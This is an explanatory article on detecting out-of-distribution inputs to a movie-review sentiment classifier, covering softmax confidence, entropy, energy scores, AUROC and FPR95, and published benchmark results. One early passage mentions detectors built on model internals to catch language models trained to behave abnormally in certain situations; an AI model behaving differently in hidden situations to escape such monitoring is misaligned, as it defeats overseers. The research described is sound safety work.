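# Out-of-distribution detection for text classifiers: how a movie-review sentiment model can flag text that is not a review

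## The classifier, the unfamiliar text and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when a machine-learning model has received an input unlike its training data. A model learns from a sample of a population of inputs, such as movie reviews, and the accuracy its developers measure applies only to other inputs from that population. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "closed-set assumption" for the premise that every later input will come from the same population, but nothing ensures this once the model is in use.

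A sentiment classifier labels a text by the attitude it expresses, and the simplest kind has two labels, "positive" and "negative". Pang and Lee (2004), in *A Sentimental Education*, chose movie reviews partly because a program can read the correct label off the reviewer's star rating, and many later researchers have used movie reviews too. A classifier trained on movie reviews will still output "positive" or "negative" for a sentence about interest rates, sometimes with a high probability. A detector, which may be part of the same model or a separate program, is meant to catch such texts so that the system can decline to answer.

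Part of the interest in this problem comes from AI safety research. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set up the tests that most early work built on. It was motivated by the danger of models failing without warning, such as a medical diagnosis model that gives a confident wrong answer when it should have flagged the case for a doctor. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda, compared the care that powerful models will need with the care people take at nuclear plants and in air traffic control. Detectors would warn the operators of such models, provided that false alarms stay rare enough for the operators to keep heeding them. A flag could also switch the system to a fail-safe policy and send the input to a person. The agenda added deliberate misuse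 to the list of things to detect, since people who misuse a system have good reason to try something new. It calls the set of inputs a model can handle its "domain of competence". A movie-review classifier has a small domain of competence and no built-in way to report that an input falls outside it.

Safety researchers have since applied the idea to the internals of large language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes detectors trained on the internal features of models that had learned to behave abnormally in certain situations. The detectors separated normal from abnormal cases well on only some tasks.

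### From a text to two probabilities

Most recent classifiers of this kind start from a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, a network that has learned general patterns of English from a large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled reviews. When a text arrives, the program splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network turns them into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the whole text. The last layer's raw outputs, called logits, are two weighted sums of those numbers, one for each label.

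Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. With *a* for the "positive" logit and *b* for the "negative" one:

P(positive) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

P(negative) = e^b / (e^a + e^b)

The two fractions share a denominator, so they add up to one whatever *a* and *b* are. There is no third fraction for "neither", so lowering one label's probability raises the other's by the same amount.

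Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^a shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. For example, logits of 6 and 5 give "positive" a probability of 73%, and so do logits of 0.5 and −0.5. If a high logit means that the network found plenty of evidence for a label, then a text with plenty of evidence for both labels can get the same output as a text with hardly any evidence for either.

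The classifier's closest output to "neither" is an even split between positive and negative. An even split is also the right output for a review that balances praise and blame, so it can't be used to identify text that isn't a review. Even splits are also uncommon, because the exponential function grows so fast. A gap of 1 between the logits gives the higher-scoring class 73%, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this growth as the reason unfamiliar inputs seldom produce evenly spread probabilities.

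Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2* is a sentiment classifier that labels 91.3% of held-out review excerpts correctly. According to its documentation, its developers also tested it on the sentence "This film was filmed in" followed by the name of a country, which expresses no opinion. The model gave "positive" a probability of 0.89 when the country was France but 0.08 when it was Afghanistan, with the remaining 0.92 going to "negative".

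Much of the research uses two datasets of movie reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. SST-2 is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of short review excerpts that annotators rated on a five-point scale. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) describes how researchers usually convert the ratings to two labels, by deleting the neutral sentences and labelling the rest positive or negative. Counts of the treebank's size vary from under 11,000 reviews to almost 70,000 items because it has labels for phrases within sentences as well as for whole sentences. IMDB consists of full-length reviews by amateurs, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) explains that IMDB includes only strong opinions. Reviews rated 7 or more out of 10 count as positive,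 those rated 4 or less count as negative, and those in between are excluded. The training data for a classifier built on either dataset therefore contain no examples labelled "neutral" or "not a review".

### Four example texts

Four short texts, invented for illustration, serve to compare the methods of detection.

| Short name | Text | Where it comes from | Writer's opinion of a film? |
|---|---|---|---|
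| The mixed review | "A dull script, rescued by two superb performances" | A movie review | Yes, in both directions |
| The rate-rise story | "The central bank raised interest rates by a quarter of a point on Thursday" | A news article | None |
| The awards report | "The film won three awards on Sunday and has taken $80 million worldwide" | A news article | None |
| The plot summary | "A lonely widower falls in love with the thief who robbed his shop" | A film listing | None |

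The rate-rise story should be the easiest to detect. In *Self-Supervised Losses for One-Class Textual Anomaly Detection*, Mai, Davies and Griffin (2022) call a setting "far" when the unfamiliar texts come from a different dataset. Their example is almost the same as this case, a sentiment model that has to pick out news articles. In the harder "near" settings, the unfamiliar texts are more similar to the familiar ones, for example another class from the same dataset.

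Even so, counting familiar words is not enough. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, measured how closely a text's vocabulary matched the average vocabulary of the SST-2 training excerpts. News stories from the AG-News collection scored about the same as new SST-2 excerpts, probably because an excerpt of a dozen words shares little vocabulary with any average.

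The awards report is harder to flag because it is about a film and contains "won", a word a reviewer might well use in praise but which here describes a jury's decision.

The plot summary may be the hardest of the four to detect, because reviews normally contain plot summary too. Pang and Lee gave the example "The protagonist tries to protect her good name", which contains the word "good" but conveys nothing about the author's opinion and could easily appear in a hostile review. They trained a program to distinguish opinion from plain description, using 5,000 snippets from reviews and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries, and then used it to remove the descriptive sentences from whole reviews. On average, only about 60% of the words remained. If the program was roughly right, about 40% of a typical review in their collection was not opinion, so a detector that learns what full-length reviews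 look like also learns what plot summaries look like.

Their simple program told the two apart correctly on 92% of sentences, but it learned from thousands of examples of each kind. A detector usually has only reviews to learn from.

Pang and Lee also tested the reverse, giving their sentiment classifier only the sentences that the program had marked as descriptive. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 71%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. Presumably some of those sentences contained opinion, and perhaps certain kinds of plot go with certain ratings. Either way, text that is mostly description can contain cues that a sentiment classifier can use.

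### Unfamiliar, wrong, or beside the question

In-distribution text comes from the same source as the training data, here movie reviews, and out-of-distribution (OOD) text comes from a different source, here mainly news. How finely to divide sources is a choice. Chiang and Lee point out that SST-2 could count as OOD for a model trained on IMDB because its texts are much shorter, or as in-distribution because both datasets contain movie reviews with the same two labels. They treat every dataset except the one the model was trained on as OOD, and add that some are further from the training data than others.

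Three questions about a text are separate: whether it is unfamiliar, whether the classifier's answer is wrong, and whether "positive or negative?" applies to it at all. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the first two as separate detection problems. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. The model labelled 94.4% of these unfamiliar reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% it managed on movie reviews. A detector that flags all the Yelp reviews is working as intended, but it discards thousands of correct answers. A classifier can also be wrong about familiar text. The simple IMDB classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained got 11.9% of its test reviews wrong, although they all came from the same source as its training data.

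Researchers pay less attention to whether a text expresses a sentiment at all, and some tests deliberately exclude texts that don't. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) tests a movie-review sentiment model on social media posts, which differ from reviews in topic, style and length. The researchers removed the posts labelled neutral, leaving only those labelled positive or negative. The test can therefore measure how the model handles unfamiliar opinions, but not how it handles text that expresses no opinion.

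The rate-rise story has no right answer, so the classifier's answer cannot be an error in the ordinary sense. Chiang and Lee advise that the model make no prediction for such texts, since the result might not make any sense. Adding a "neutral" label would only partly help, because examples of lukewarm reviews don't teach a model about central banks. The plot summary poses a different problem. It may be entirely familiar text for a model trained on full-length reviews, in which case even a perfect detector of unfamiliar text would let it through to be classified as positive or negative, though neither label applies.

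### Semantic shift and background shift

News differs from reviews in many ways, some of which affect a given detector more than others. Arora and colleagues divide a text's features into semantic features, which correlate with the label (such as the words "superb" and "dull" in a review), and background features, which do not and include genre, topic, length and style.

Their formal version makes two assumptions. The first is that semantic and background features are independent, so the probability of a text equals the probability of its semantic features multiplied by the probability of its background features. The second is that each background feature is equally common in positive and negative reviews, while the frequency of semantic features changes with the label. These probabilities describe the true population of texts, not what a particular model has learned about it.

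A background shift mainly changes the background features. Arora and colleagues give the example of moving from IMDB to GoodReads, a book-review site, where "best" and "beautifully" still indicate praise but "book" replaces "movie". A semantic shift mainly changes the features that determine the label, and typically happens when a new class appears. Their example is a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers.

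By Bayes' rule, the probability of "positive" given a text is proportional to the share of positive reviews multiplied by the probability of that text among positive reviews. The background features contribute the same factor to "positive" and "negative", so it cancels. An ideal classifier's two probabilities therefore depend only on the semantic features, and a pure background shift, however large, can't be detected from them. Real classifiers can respond to background features too. The country where a film was shot expresses no opinion and should count as background, but it moved the output of Hugging Face's model from 0.89 to 0.08.

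A news article differs from a movie review in both its background and its semantic features. The semantic features differ because the article lacks the property that the labels describe, not because it expresses a third kind of sentiment. In a footnote, Arora and colleagues set aside task shift, where inputs belong to a different task, on the grounds that users usually know what a model is for. A news article given to a sentiment classifier looks much like task shift.

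Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, define the categories differently. They use "background shift" only when the set of labels stays the same, as when an IMDB model receives SST-2 excerpts. They count movie reviews given to a newsgroup-post classifier as semantic shift. By the same reasoning, news given to a movie-review classifier is also semantic shift.

Neither background shift nor semantic shift seems quite right as a label for all the example texts. The rate-rise story has a large background shift and almost no semantic features. The awards report has a smaller background shift and includes the word "won" to mislead the classifier. The plot summary has hardly any background shift compared with a full-length review, and its words "lonely" and "love" refer to the characters. Arora and colleagues recommend choosing a detection method by the kind of shift one expects,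 though they admit that both kinds can occur together. Their advice is hard to follow for news, because the kind of shift depends on the article and on whose definition one adopts.

### A score, a threshold and three measures

Nearly every detector consists of an anomaly score and a threshold. The score is a number computed for each text, and a higher number means a more unusual text. The system flags any text whose score lies above the threshold. Methods differ mainly in how they compute the score. (Many papers run the scale the other way, so that low numbers mean unusual texts. That changes the sign and nothing else.)

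Suppose four reviews have oddness scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three news articles have scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. One review scores higher than two of the articles, so no threshold separates the groups perfectly.

| Threshold | Articles caught | Reviews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.45 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |

Accuracy is a poor summary of such a detector because, where reviews vastly outnumber articles, a detector that never flags anything is almost always right. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore adopted the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD text scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution text. The toy case has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of an article and a review. The article at 0.4 scores higher than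 three reviews, the article at 0.5 higher than the same three, and the article at 0.7 higher than all four. That makes 10 pairs out of 12, an AUROC of 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and perfect separation gives 100%. The curve plots the share of articles caught against the share of reviews wrongly flagged as the threshold moves, and the area under it in the toy case is also 10/12.

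A detector in use needs a particular threshold, and two further measures describe its performance at a strict one. FAR95, the false-alarm rate at 95% recall, is the share of in-distribution texts that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD texts. With three articles, reaching 95% recall means catching all three, so the threshold has to be below 0.4. The detector then also flags the review at 0.6, which is one of four reviews, so FAR95 is 25%.

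The miss rate at 95% acceptance is the share of OOD texts that the system fails to flag when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution texts. Here that means accepting all four reviews, so the threshold rises to 0.6. The articles at 0.4 and 0.5 pass unflagged, and the miss rate is two in three, or 67%. FAR95 matters most to people who submit real reviews and want an answer, and the miss rate to whoever has to rely on the labels afterwards.

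Researchers use the name "FPR95", the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, for both measures, depending on which texts they count as positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD texts as positive, so its false positives are reviews wrongly flagged as OOD, and its FPR95 is FAR95. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which sets out an influential method for images, treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the miss rate. Uppaal and colleagues follow that usage, as does the more recent *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

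An appendix to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that use each definition of FPR95 and criticizes them for citing one another while switching definitions without explanation. AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same when the positive class is swapped and the score's sign is reversed. Readers have to check which class a paper treats as positive before comparing its FPR95 with another paper's. In the toy case, the same detector on the same seven texts has an FPR95 of 25% under one definition and 67% under the other.

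## Using the classifier's own confidence

The simplest anomaly score needs only the classifier itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the probability of the classifier's top label, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and treated a low value as a sign that the text was unfamiliar or the answer was wrong. They offered it as a baseline for later methods. The reasoning is that training pushes the probabilities for familiar texts towards 0 or 1, and that the classifier should be less confident on other kinds of text.

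For each incoming text, the detector works as follows:

1. Run the classifier and read off its two logits.
2. Convert them to probabilities with the softmax function.
3. Take the larger probability, which is the MSP.
4. Subtract it from 1 to get an anomaly score.
5. Flag the text if the score is above the threshold.

With two labels, the larger probability is never below 0.5, so the anomaly score ranges from 0 to 0.5. The logits in this table are invented.

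| Text | "Positive" logit | "Negative" logit | MSP | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mixed review | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The rate-rise story | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| The plot summary | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| The awards report | 2.6 | −1.4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The mixed review, the only review among the four texts, gets the highest anomaly score. A threshold of 0.2 flags the rate-rise story, but any threshold that does so also flags the review. A real classifier would produce different scores, but the problem would remain because a good classifier should be unsure about a mixed review. The awards report easily passes as a review because "won" raises the "positive" logit.

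Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a literal measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the MSP averaged 91%. Using MSP to detect the noise still achieved an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually scored higher than the noise. MSP can work as long as familiar inputs score higher than unfamiliar ones, even if both score high.

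### Only the gap counts

Researchers have proposed several other scores based on the same outputs. With two labels, most of them turn out to be MSP in disguise, because the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. Write *d* for the higher logit minus the lower one. Then

MSP = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

so a bigger gap always means a higher MSP.

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. With two labels, if the preferred one has probability *p*, the entropy is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which falls steadily as *p* rises from 0.5 to 1. Entropy and MSP therefore rank any collection of texts in the same order of confidence, and they must have the same AUROC because AUROC depends only on that order. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a close relative of entropy, the divergence of the probabilities from an even split, and found that its results closely tracked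 those of MSP. For their two-label sentiment classifier, the divergence and MSP had to rank texts identically.

Temperature scaling divides both logits by a constant *T* before the softmax, usually to make the probabilities match observed accuracy. This changes the gap between the logits from *d* to *d*/*T*. If *T* is above 1, every probability moves closer to an even split, but the texts keep the same ranking by confidence. With three or more labels, scaling can change the ranking, because texts with the same top probability can differ in how the rest is divided among the other labels.

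Published results are consistent with this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) compared a dozen detectors on classifiers built from two pretrained models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. On every two-label task, MSP and entropy have the same AUROC to two decimal places. Temperature scaling changed the AUROC on those tasks by at most about a third of a percentage point. Rounding may explain that small change, because a computer can store two probabilities very close to 1 as the same number, which creates ties. On a patent-classification task with more labels, temperature scaling raised RoBERTa's AUROC from 70% to 86%.

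### What the energy score can add

The gap between the two logits doesn't reflect their overall level. For example, logits of (−2, 3) and (−4, 1) both give the preferred label a probability of 0.993, though both logits in the second pair are lower by 2. Lower logits might be a sign that the text is unfamiliar.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed a score that preserves the overall level of the logits. The score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, log(e^a + e^b), which is 3.01 for the first pair and 1.01 for the second. The energy is the negative of this score, so a higher energy means a more unusual text. In the paper's example, an image classifier gave 100% confidence to a familiar image and 99% to an unfamiliar one, but their energies differed clearly, at −11.19 and −7.11.

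On the invented logits, energy does much better than MSP. The energy is −0.56 for the rate-rise story, −1.63 for the plot summary, −1.71 for the mixed review and −2.62 for the awards report. A threshold between −1.71 and −1.63 would flag two of the three outside texts and accept the review. But this result depends on the invented logits, and a trained classifier may not produce similar ones.

To see why, split the logarithm into two parts. With *m* for the average of the two logits,

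log(e^a + e^b) = m + log(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2))

The second part depends only on the gap and grows with it, so on its own it would rank texts exactly as MSP does. Any difference between the energy and MSP rankings must therefore come from *m*. In the table, *m* is 1.0 for the mixed review and −0.3 for the rate-rise story, which is why energy separates them.

The classifier turns the embedding *h* into logits using two lists of weights, *u* for "positive" and *v* for "negative". Apart from a constant, *m* is half of (*u* + *v*)·*h*, so we need to know what training does to *u* + *v*.

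Classifiers normally learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a positive review is −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability of "positive". Its gradient is −(1 − *p*)*h* for *u* and +(1 − *p*)*h* for *v*. These are equal and opposite, so a training step adds to *u* exactly what it subtracts from *v*, and their sum doesn't change. For a negative review the signs swap, and the sum is still unchanged. The same holds for the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, because equal and opposite gradients still produce equal and opposite steps. Weight decay, which is often added to pull all weights towards zero, only shrinks the sum.

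So after training, *u* + *v* is left over from the weights' random initialization. Training also changes the embedding, but the gradient that reaches *h* is a multiple of *u* − *v*, so nothing in the loss favors a higher *m* for reviews than for news. News may still happen to differ from reviews along *u* + *v*, in which case energy could help or hurt, depending on which of the two has the higher *m*.

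With more than two labels, energy can differ between texts that have the same confidence and the same average logit. For example, logits of (3, 3, −6) and (0.46, −0.23, −0.23) both average zero and give the top label a probability of about 50%, but the log of the summed exponentials is 3.7 for the first and 1.2 for the second. The first text strongly resembles two of the known classes, while the second doesn't strongly resemble any. With only two labels, texts with the same confidence can differ in energy only if their average logits differ.

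Jelenić and colleagues effectively tested this by training classifiers on three datasets with many labels and on versions of the same datasets with only two. They then tested both sets of classifiers against the same kind of outside text. The figures below are the AUROC of energy minus that of MSP, in percentage points.

| Training data | RoBERTa, all labels | RoBERTa, two labels | ELECTRA, all labels | ELECTRA, two labels |
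|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | +15.7 | −1.5 | +6.1 | −0.7 |
| Amazon reviews | +3.3 | +0.9 | +2.9 | −2.4 |
| Movie genres | +11.4 | +7.3 | +6.6 | −2.9 |

Energy scored better than MSP in all six comparisons with the full set of labels, but worse in four of six with only two labels. Its 7.3-point gain on movie genres shows that the average logit can carry useful information, but energy scored worse than MSP on the same data with ELECTRA. On SST-2, energy matched MSP with RoBERTa and was two points worse with ELECTRA.

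Other results on sentiment data are similar. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* trained RoBERTa separately on IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp and tested each classifier on the other two datasets. Energy was worse than MSP in all six pairings, but never by much more than a point. In all six tests of newsgroup-topic classifiers, which had four or five labels, energy was better by 1 to 5 points. The paper attributes this difference to the kind of shift, which was background shift in the sentiment tests and semantic shift in the topic tests.

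The number of labels seems a better explanation. In *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) tested sentiment classifiers on text from unrelated tasks. This counts as semantic shift, yet energy still scored slightly lower, with 87.7% against 88.9% for SST-2 and 93.9% against 94.7% for IMDB. For a classifier with 20 newsgroup labels, however, energy cut the miss rate at 95% acceptance from 30.5% to 15.8%. There is little reason to expect such a gain for a movie-review model with two labels.

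### Tests with other reviews and with news

The first test of MSP on sentiment used other kinds of review as the outside text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small classifier on IMDB, representing each review as the average of its word vectors (one list of numbers per word). MSP separated IMDB test reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%, and from snippets by professional film critics with an AUROC of 94%.

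These are high figures for texts that share so much with the training data, but they are weak evidence about news, since all the outside texts expressed opinions. The probabilities also show that a low MSP value can mean either an unfamiliar text or a familiar one that is hard to classify. The classifier gave its most probable label an average of 62% on product reviews and 63% on snippets, compared with 74% on the IMDB reviews it got wrong. The score alone doesn't show which problem caused a low value. That may be acceptable if the system declines to answer in both cases, but not if it discards news and sends difficult reviews to a person.

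Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They trained eleven classifiers on SST-2 and tested MSP as the detector for each, using five collections of outside text that none of the classifiers had seen during training. The older models included a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, and networks built on published word vectors such as word2vec. The newer ones were fine-tuned pretrained models. The table gives FAR95, the percentage of real review excerpts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outside texts. Random scores would give 95%.

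| Outside text | Bag-of-words | Averaged word2vec | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (posts to discussion groups) | 100 | 100 | 29 | 22 |
| Multi30K (image captions) | 61 | 57 | 23 | 61 |
| RTE (sentence pairs from a reasoning test) | 100 | 100 | 29 | 36 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs based on captions) | 81 | 83 | 28 | 29 |
| WMT16 (sentences from a translation test) | 100 | 91 | 44 | 65 |
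| Mean | 88.4 | 86.2 | 30.5 | 43.0 |

Pretraining made a large difference, but the reason is less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues rejected the explanation that pretrained models are more accurate. They also doubted that the amount of text was enough to explain it, because BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens, while the GloVe word vectors learned from about 840 billion and did much worse. One of their partial explanations was the variety of the pretraining text.

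BERT Large has a clearly better FAR95 than RoBERTa in the table, but their mean AUROCs were almost equal, at 88.4% and 88.7%. AUROC counts every pair of texts equally, while FAR95 depends heavily on the outside texts that a classifier is most confident about, because the threshold has to catch 95% of all outside texts. RoBERTa apparently gave a minority of outside texts very high confidence, which a comparison of AUROC alone would miss.

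WMT16 was the hardest of the five collections for all four pretrained models, and it is probably the closest to the rate-rise story. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it only as the English side of an English–German translation dataset, but the sentences are very likely news, because the WMT translation competitions are best known for news. A service that set the RoBERTa detector's threshold to catch 95% of these sentences would also flag about 650 of every 1,000 real review excerpts.

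A looser threshold rejects fewer reviews but accepts more outside text. Zhou and colleagues tested the large version of RoBERTa with the same training data and the same source of outside sentences, and got nearly the same AUROC, 84% against 83%. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of reviews, 69% of the WMT16 sentences also passed as reviews (a measure they call FAR95). A detector with an AUROC in the mid-80s can therefore still reject most reviews or accept most of the probable news, depending on the threshold.

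Jelenić and colleagues tested MSP on text that definitely comes from news, the One Billion Word Benchmark. *No News is Good News* (Ngo, 2021) describes this benchmark as single sentences taken from news articles. Against SST-2 excerpts, MSP reached an AUROC of 72% with RoBERTa and 74% with ELECTRA. This means that in more than a quarter of pairs of one news sentence and one review excerpt, the classifier gave the news sentence the higher confidence. These figures are lower than those in the WMT16 tests, but the news collection and the training runs both differ, so it is hard to say which accounts for the gap.

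Detection also depends on the training reviews. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a classifier trained on IMDB separated its own reviews from the WMT16 sentences with an AUROC of 93%, compared with 84% for SST-2. IMDB reviews are long and leave out lukewarm opinions, so the classifier should score few of them near 50/50. SST-2 excerpts average about ten words and give the classifier less evidence. Even with IMDB, a threshold that accepted 95% of reviews also accepted half of the WMT16 sentences.

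Jelenić and colleagues found that cutting their three datasets down to two labels raised the AUROC of MSP in every case, by as much as 20 points. They offer a similar explanation, which is that the model had fewer classes to confuse, so fewer familiar texts were ambiguous and low confidence became a better sign of outside text. Having two labels is therefore not in itself a handicap for MSP. Movie reviews are difficult because so many genuine ones resemble the mixed review.

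### Why some older classifiers preferred newsgroup posts

On 20 Newsgroups, four of the seven older models did worse than random guessing. The bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 17%, so when a post on motorcycles or computer hardware was paired with a film review, it was more confident about the post 83% of the time. Reversing its score would have made it a decent detector of these posts, but nobody could have known this without testing on them first.

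The length of the text may explain the high confidence. The newsgroup posts in the *Classical* benchmark averaged more than 200 words, compared with about ten for SST-2. A bag-of-words classifier adds up a weight for every word, so a longer text has more terms in the sum. If the words of a post favor "positive" or "negative" at random, the typical gap between the logits grows with the square root of the number of words. Going from 10 words to 220 multiplies the gap by about 4.7, so a gap of 0.5 becomes 2.3 and the preferred label's probability rises from 62% to 91%. If most of the words favor the same label, the gap grows faster.

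This account fits the bag-of-words result but not the results from classifiers that average word vectors. An average divides the sum by the number of words, so random leanings should cancel out in a long post. In the same example, the gap would shrink to about 0.1 and the probability to 53%, which would make the posts look more unusual than the excerpts. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that the posts looked less unusual, with an AUROC of 19% for averaged word2vec vectors, almost as bad as the bag-of-words result, and 30% for averaged GloVe vectors.

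Perhaps the posts' vocabulary leans toward one sentiment label. Averaging over hundreds of words removes chance variation and leaves the overall lean. If technical language leans negative, for example, nearly every post will get the same label with similar confidence, while ten-word excerpts will vary widely and many will land near an even split. Counting the labels the posts received would be an easy way to check this, but the published tables give only detection scores.

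The earlier IMDB classifier also averaged word vectors, and it was less confident about critics' snippets than about full-length reviews. In both studies, then, the averaging classifiers were more confident about the longer texts. The detector looked excellent with IMDB, where the longer texts were the familiar ones, but failed with SST-2, where they were the newsgroup posts. Two studies can't settle the cause, but some of that AUROC of 94% may reflect length rather than success at recognising unfamiliar writing.

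Pretrained models don't share the weakness on newsgroup posts, where RoBERTa had its lowest false-alarm rate. Long texts that contain opinions can still mislead them. Jelenić and colleagues tested SST-2 classifiers on Yelp reviews and got an AUROC of 54% with RoBERTa and 43% with ELECTRA. They suggest that the longer Yelp reviews contain more clues to the writer's attitude, so the classifiers are more confident about them, and more often right. However, RoBERTa scored 76% on the same pair of datasets in the *Classical* benchmark. This gap of more than 20 points is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

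### Recent work on confidence scores

Most of these tests are from 2016 to 2023. The main criticism since then concerns the idea of using confidence to detect unfamiliar text. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that MSP, entropy and energy measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, which differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training population. For example, a familiar input can be ambiguous, like the mixed review, and an unfamiliar one can look like a clear case of a known class, like the awards report.

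They demonstrated both failures with images. Some photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, contain objects from several classes, so classifiers are unsure about them. When the familiar images were all of this kind, the AUROC was only about 60%. In the other failure, a classifier trained to tell cars from trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Its confidence was nearly the same for dogs and real trucks, so no threshold could have separated them. Like a sentiment model, that classifier had two labels, and it had learned only what distinguishes one from the other.

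Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate on familiar data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar examples, MSP let through 96% of the examples from SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions, while random scores would have let through 95%. This result counts less against MSP than it seems to, because SNLI has the same task and labels, and the classifier's answers may well have been right.

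The second outside dataset, QNLI, is a better test because its examples pair a question with a sentence from Wikipedia. In the paper's table, MSP let through 83% of these examples and energy let through 88%, though the main text gives a higher figure. Energy did no better than MSP here, even with three labels.

Despite this argument, confidence scores may still work on some outside text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MSP often remains competitive with more elaborate methods on image benchmarks. They also found that it improved sharply when a model's pretraining had included images similar to the outside ones. Something similar may help text classifiers, since language models are usually pretrained on a lot of news. But fine-tuning on reviews alone doesn't train a classifier to be less confident on news, so some researchers also train on outside text.

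Work from 2026 uses MSP mainly as a baseline. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) trained a news-topic classifier on AG News and tested it on four other text collections. The paper's new confidence score had a higher AUROC than MSP on all four, but methods that compare a text with the training data did best overall. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), calls MSP a useful baseline but not a sufficient safety mechanism, because softmax probabilities only compare the known classes with one another.

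Larger models help to a degree. Li and colleagues tested MSP on outside images chosen to be hard to distinguish from those in ImageNet. It missed 83% of them with ResNet-18, a small network, and still missed 56% with DINOv2, a far larger model pretrained on internet-scale data.

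## Using the probability a language model gives the text

A detector can also measure how probable a text would be as a movie review. A developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model, such as GPT-2, on the reviews without their labels. The detector then gives a high anomaly score to text that the fine-tuned model predicts badly.

This should help with the mixed review, which got the highest anomaly score under MSP. It is hard to classify, but its wording is typical of reviews, so the language model should give it a high probability.

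### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model of this kind processes a text from left to right. At each position, GPT-2 computes a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. After "A dull script, rescued by two superb", a model fine-tuned on reviews might give "performances" a probability of 0.4 and "mortgages" almost none. The detector looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next, moves on one position and repeats. The probability of the whole text is the product of these numbers:

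p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here *T* is the number of tokens. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to raise this product for the training reviews. The probabilities at each position must add up to one, so raising the probability of words that suit a review lowers the total probability of other words.

Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.4. Their product is 0.0004. Every further token multiplies the total by a number below one, so long texts have tiny totals however ordinary they are. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging the logarithms over the tokens:

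perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}))

The four logarithms are −1.61, −2.30, −3.00 and −0.92. Their average is −1.96, so the perplexity is exp(1.96), or about 7.1. A model that spread its probability evenly over 7.1 tokens at every position would have the same perplexity. If the text continued with four more tokens of the same probabilities, the product of all eight probabilities would fall to 0.00000016, but the perplexity would still be 7.1.

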